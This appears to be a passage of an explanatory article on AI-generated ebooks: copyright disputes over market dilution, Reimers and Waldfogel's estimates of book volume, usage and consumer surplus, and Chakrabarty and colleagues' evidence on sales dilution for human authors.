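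Even if courts decide that training is fair use, an AI-generated book can still infringe copyright by being too similar to an earlier one. De Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of a novel about children who do magic. Many such novels can exist, but one whose characters are named Harry and Hermione is probably illegal.

The largest pending case combines lawsuits by authors, The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Much of the argument is about *market dilution*, a theory that a court first set out in *Kadrey*. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) explains that, under this theory, large numbers of AI books could crowd out human work even if none copies a particular human book, and courts should count that harm against fair use under the fourth factor. At least 44 of the 56 briefs filed by outside groups and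 individuals discuss dilution.

Publishers warn of lost revenue and of human books becoming harder to find. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replies that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, its author has no right to keep them off the market. The US government also backs OpenAI and called the dilution argument "deeply flawed" in a September filing, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

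By the reasoning of the 2024 paper, the critics are right that lost sales alone are not a loss to society, since readers who switch to AI books presumably prefer them at the price. The danger is that human writers will earn too little to keep experimenting. Whether that happens is a question of evidence, and economists have joined both sides of the OpenAI copyright case. Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the plaintiffs (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026), while Gans filed one that OpenAI quotes in its support (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The two sides had finished their written arguments by late November 2026, but the judge had not yet scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

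## Have language models produced books that readers value?

LLMs have added a huge number of books that almost nobody reads and a smaller number that find a modest audience. This is the main finding of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). Imke Reimers, an economist at Cornell University, had worked with Waldfogel on the earlier study of self-publishing. They released the paper in January 2026 and have revised it at least twice. In the May revision, they checked books for AI-generated text for the first time, and their estimate of the benefit to readers fell sharply.

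### Counting the books

Official records show no surge in new books through 2024. Copyright registrations for text hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new ISBNs, the identifying numbers that publishers get for their books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Many self-published authors don't register copyright or get an ISBN, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted ebooks on Amazon, which has over two-thirds of the world ebook market. They used the site's advanced search to find how many English-language ebooks came out each month from 2020 to 2025 in each of 30 categories.

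Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Some of the growth came before ChatGPT, since releases had reached about 120,000 a month by late 2022, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases grew 9.1-fold in travel and 5.3-fold in self-help, but only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction.

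Some authors were publishing at a rate that is hard to explain without AI. In eight small subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel followed closely for the January version, each year's tenth most prolific author used to publish about 20 books. By 2025 the figure was over 100. One author had 456 titles, which had received 37 ratings in total.

To measure AI use directly, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through a detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as an AI book if the detector did not classify its preview as fully human. The detector classified under 5 percent of the previews as mixed, so few cases were borderline. The AI share was close to zero through 2022, then reached 30 percent during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and passed 60 percent in 2025. This is roughly what you would expect if AI accounted for all the growth, because when releases triple, two-thirds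 of them are additional.

### How the average can fall while the choice improves

Suppose 1,000 books come out in a month, and 100 of them pass some threshold of popularity. A few years later, 3,000 come out in a month, and 150 pass. The share that passes has halved, so a book picked at random is likely to be worse. But the 100th-best book, which used to only just pass, now ranks above 50 others that also pass. Readers who choose only from the top of the list are better off.

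Reimers and Waldfogel checked whether this had happened by drawing a random sample of 331,360 ebooks, about 160 for each category and month, and weighting it to represent all ten million released over the six years. Amazon does not publish sales figures, so they measured a book's use by how many customers had rated it. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they looked up the same books in February and April 2026, worked out how fast ratings build up at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release.

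Average use fell after 2022, as did use at any given percentile. For example, a book with more ratings than 90 percent of that month's releases had fewer ratings than its counterpart in 2021. But use at a given rank generally rose. Categories where releases grew fastest had the largest falls in average use and the largest gains at a given rank, which is some evidence that the new books caused both changes.

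Among the 200 most-rated books in each category and month, Reimers and Waldfogel found no detectable improvement. The gains appeared further down the rankings. Beyond 600th place, a 10 percent increase in releases was associated with about 12 percent more ratings at the same rank. Books at those ranks sell few copies. By the January estimates, a book ranked 1,000th in its category and month sold an average of 397 copies over five years, with a median of 57. Cheap recording had brought music listeners unexpected hits, but the improvement in books was in the middle of the market.

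### Why AI books get fewer ratings

AI-written books released from 2023 to 2025 drew about 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Their average rating was also about a fifth of a star lower, and their sales ranks were worse.

This could be because AI makes books worse or because weaker writers are more likely to use it. To separate the two explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released since 2008 in the eight subcategories, which include fantasy, world history and US travel, and ran the detector on 9,120 of the recent ones. The detector found AI use in more than 40 percent of the books by authors who debuted after 2022, but in about 10 percent of those by authors who were already active. Among the established authors, those who had been less successful before 2023 used AI more.

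They could also compare books with and without AI by the same author:

| Release year | AI books compared with all human-written books | AI books compared with the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer ratings | 35% fewer ratings |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer |

Most of the gap is therefore due to who uses AI. The same-author comparison leaves only 35 to 40 percent of it.

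The overall gap clearly narrowed between 2023 and 2025, partly because better authors started using AI. Reimers and Waldfogel also argue that the technology improved, because the same-author gap shrank too, from 35 to 29 percent. The evidence for this is weak, since that change is well within the margin of error, and when they adjusted for how many AI books an author had already written, the gap was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2024.

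### What the extra books are worth to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel then estimated how much consumer surplus readers would have lost if the year's AI books had never come out and the human-written books had stayed the same. They used a *nested logit*, a standard model of how people choose among products. In this model, the surplus from a set of books is proportional to

ln(1 + (Σ exp(δⱼ / (1 − σ)))^(1 − σ))

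Here δⱼ is the appeal of book j, inferred from its adjusted ratings, and Σ means the sum over all available books. The substitution parameter σ, between 0 and 1, describes how readily people swap one book for another. When σ is near 1, books are almost interchangeable and an extra one adds very little. If the number of equally appealing books doubles, the term after the plus sign grows by 68 percent when σ is 0.25 but by only 19 percent when σ is 0.75.

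Their main estimate uses a σ of 0.443, taken from their 2021 paper on reviews and star ratings for books. The table gives the gain in consumer surplus from AI books in each year at this value and, for comparison, at two others.

| Year | Books released | AI share | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.443 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
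| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 3.2% |

The gains are small because AI books get so little use. Working backward through the formula from the 2025 estimate implies that they made up 53 percent of releases but only about 12 percent of the use of that year's new books. It also implies that, without AI, a little under half of that use would have gone to human-written books, giving each about 5 or 6 percent more readers.

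The 2021 figure for σ predates AI books, so using it assumes that AI books compete with human-written books just as human-written books compete with each other. The model also puts all books in one group, so an AI guide to Lisbon takes readers from romances in the same proportion as from other travel guides. That can't be right, but it is hard to say whether it makes the total too high or too low.

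### From "a quarter to a half" to "only modestly"

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel had projected that LLMs could raise consumer surplus by "a quarter to a half" in the long run. They had no AI detection yet, so they compared the books of 2020–2022 with those of 2023–2025. If the number of books had stayed the same, surplus would have fallen by 13 percent, because the average book was worse. The actual increase, from 3.6 million books to 6.7 million, raised surplus by 21 percent. Doubling the earlier number would have raised surplus by 24 percent, and tripling it would have raised surplus by 53 percent. They concluded that the effect on readers appeared to be "positive and large".

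With this method, Reimers and Waldfogel attributed every difference between the two periods to LLMs. For the doubling and tripling, they drew books at random from everything released in 2023–2025. About 60 percent of those books were human-written, according to the May figures. The tripled market therefore had 1.8 times as many human-written books as before LLMs, although the real number had barely grown. Once they could identify AI books, they counted only those as the contribution of AI, and the gain for 2025 came to 7 percent. The two figures also measure different things, since one is a long-run projection and the other covers a single year's releases.

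Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin had criticized the January version in *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast *Justified Posteriors*. Fradkin, who works at Amazon, said he wanted to see an AI detector run on the 2,000 most popular books in each category before he would credit AI with their higher ratings. The May revision partly meets this demand, but uses a random sample instead of the top 2,000. Fradkin also argued that the number of ratings reflects demand for a whole category and is "just not a good measure of quality".

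Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) retitled the latest revision *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, replacing "Quality" with "Usage". They write in the abstract that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly", without giving a percentage. "Usage" is the better word, because a one-star rating counts as much as a five-star one in their main measure.

In their May conclusion, Waldfogel and Reimers distinguished commercial success from cultural importance, but suggested that the lack of improvement at the top points to "a limit to how much LLMs can help with elite cultural production". They added that this depends on how LLMs develop. Their data cover books released through December 2025, and so exclude books written with the stronger models of 2026.

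### Weak points in the estimate

The detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI. It flagged almost none of the books from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have written one with an LLM. It is harder to rule out that the detector misses some AI writing, because it checks only a book's preview and may classify an LLM's draft as human if a writer has thoroughly reworked it. If the books it misses tend to be the better AI books, the study understates AI's contribution.

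Ratings are a rougher measure. Reimers and Waldfogel checked them against sales estimates for ebooks from 2017 to 2022 and found a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. Ratings could therefore be well off for any one book, though less so for averages over thousands. The sales ranks don't depend on whether readers leave ratings, and AI books also do worse on them. The projection to six years is a bigger worry. Books from December 2025 had been out for only four months when Reimers and Waldfogel last looked them up, and the projection assumes they will keep collecting ratings the way older books did. An AI travel guide may go out of date much faster than a novel. The 2025 estimate, the largest of the three, depends most on this assumption.

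The calculation also removes AI books and leaves everything else unchanged. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, 45 percent said they used AI to assist with their work, and some of their books would have been published without it. For those books, AI added nothing to the number of titles, and the same-author comparison suggests it may have made them less appealing. The benefit is smaller still if AI also discouraged some people from writing. However, the number of human-written books stayed between about 1.2 and 1.5 million a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 1.3 million releases of all kinds in 2022, and their average use held steady. This is reassuring, but human output might have grown without AI, as it seems to have been doing before ChatGPT.

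### Are human authors losing sales?

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at the effects on writers, who can lose even when readers gain. They studied 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy and mysteries, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Their data are better than Reimers and Waldfogel's because they had daily sales from a major publisher's database and ran the full text of each book through Pangram's detector. However, they covered only genre fiction and left out books with almost no sales.

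They found that 20 percent of the novels had substantial AI text, meaning the detector flagged more than a quarter of the book. These novels brought in 12.1 percent of sales around launch. Another 17 percent of the novels had smaller amounts of AI text, which a short preview could easily miss. The share of sales going to novels with substantial AI text rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of them earned $643,000 in a year on 80,431 sales. This is consistent with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding about the top 200, because replacing a human book with an equally popular AI one doesn't improve the list.

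Chakrabarty and colleagues call the effect on other books *dilution*. The number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. That comparison overstates the problem because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The sample therefore grew from one quarter's releases to thirteen quarters' worth by early 2026. Even without AI, older titles would have accumulated and kept selling occasional copies, while new releases brought in much of the revenue.

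A fairer test compares what books earned from preorders and their first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight. It rose 35 percent for such books in the genre group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This pattern fits dilution, but eight genres is a very small sample, and the genres differ in many ways besides AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational and accept that readers may benefit from lower prices and more variety.

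Paramveer Dhillon, one of the study's co-authors, told Fortune that human authors are "likely to get squeezed" (Rogelberg 2026). Tuhin Chakrabarty partly blamed Amazon's listings, where so many AI titles match the same search terms that a little-known author's novel may no longer appear among the related books. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but doesn't tell customers, so readers can't easily avoid AI books.

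Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in only a handful of existing books. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 38 percent in the top 50 without any. Award-winning fiction averaged 19 percent. Such overlap doesn't prove that a novel copied any particular book, but it is relevant to the market dilution argument in the copyright cases, where one question is whether AI books draw on the works they compete with.

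Reimers and Waldfogel studied displacement by looking at authors' output, not their income. Authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 released more books from 2024 onward than in the years before LLMs, after adjusting for the length of their careers. In the abstract of the latest revision, they add that these authors' non-AI output held steady, so the extra books seem to have been written with AI. This is compatible with the falling revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found, because an author can publish more and still earn less from each book.

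Studies of images have found clearer harm to output, as Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that generative AI brought more sellers and more variety to a large marketplace for stock images but sharply reduced the output of non-AI images. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that established creators of anime- and manga-style art produced less after text-to-image AI became available. Peukert and colleagues (2024) found that stock-image creators cut back because they learned that AI developers were training on their work, not because of competition from AI images.

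The studies' results may differ partly because Goldberg and Lam tracked images rather than artists. Some of the decline they found could reflect established artists switching to AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel pointed out in January. That would not explain the result for anime and manga artists, whose own output fell. Images may also be easier to replace than books. Someone who needs a picture of a sunset for a brochure probably doesn't care who made it, whereas many readers follow particular authors.
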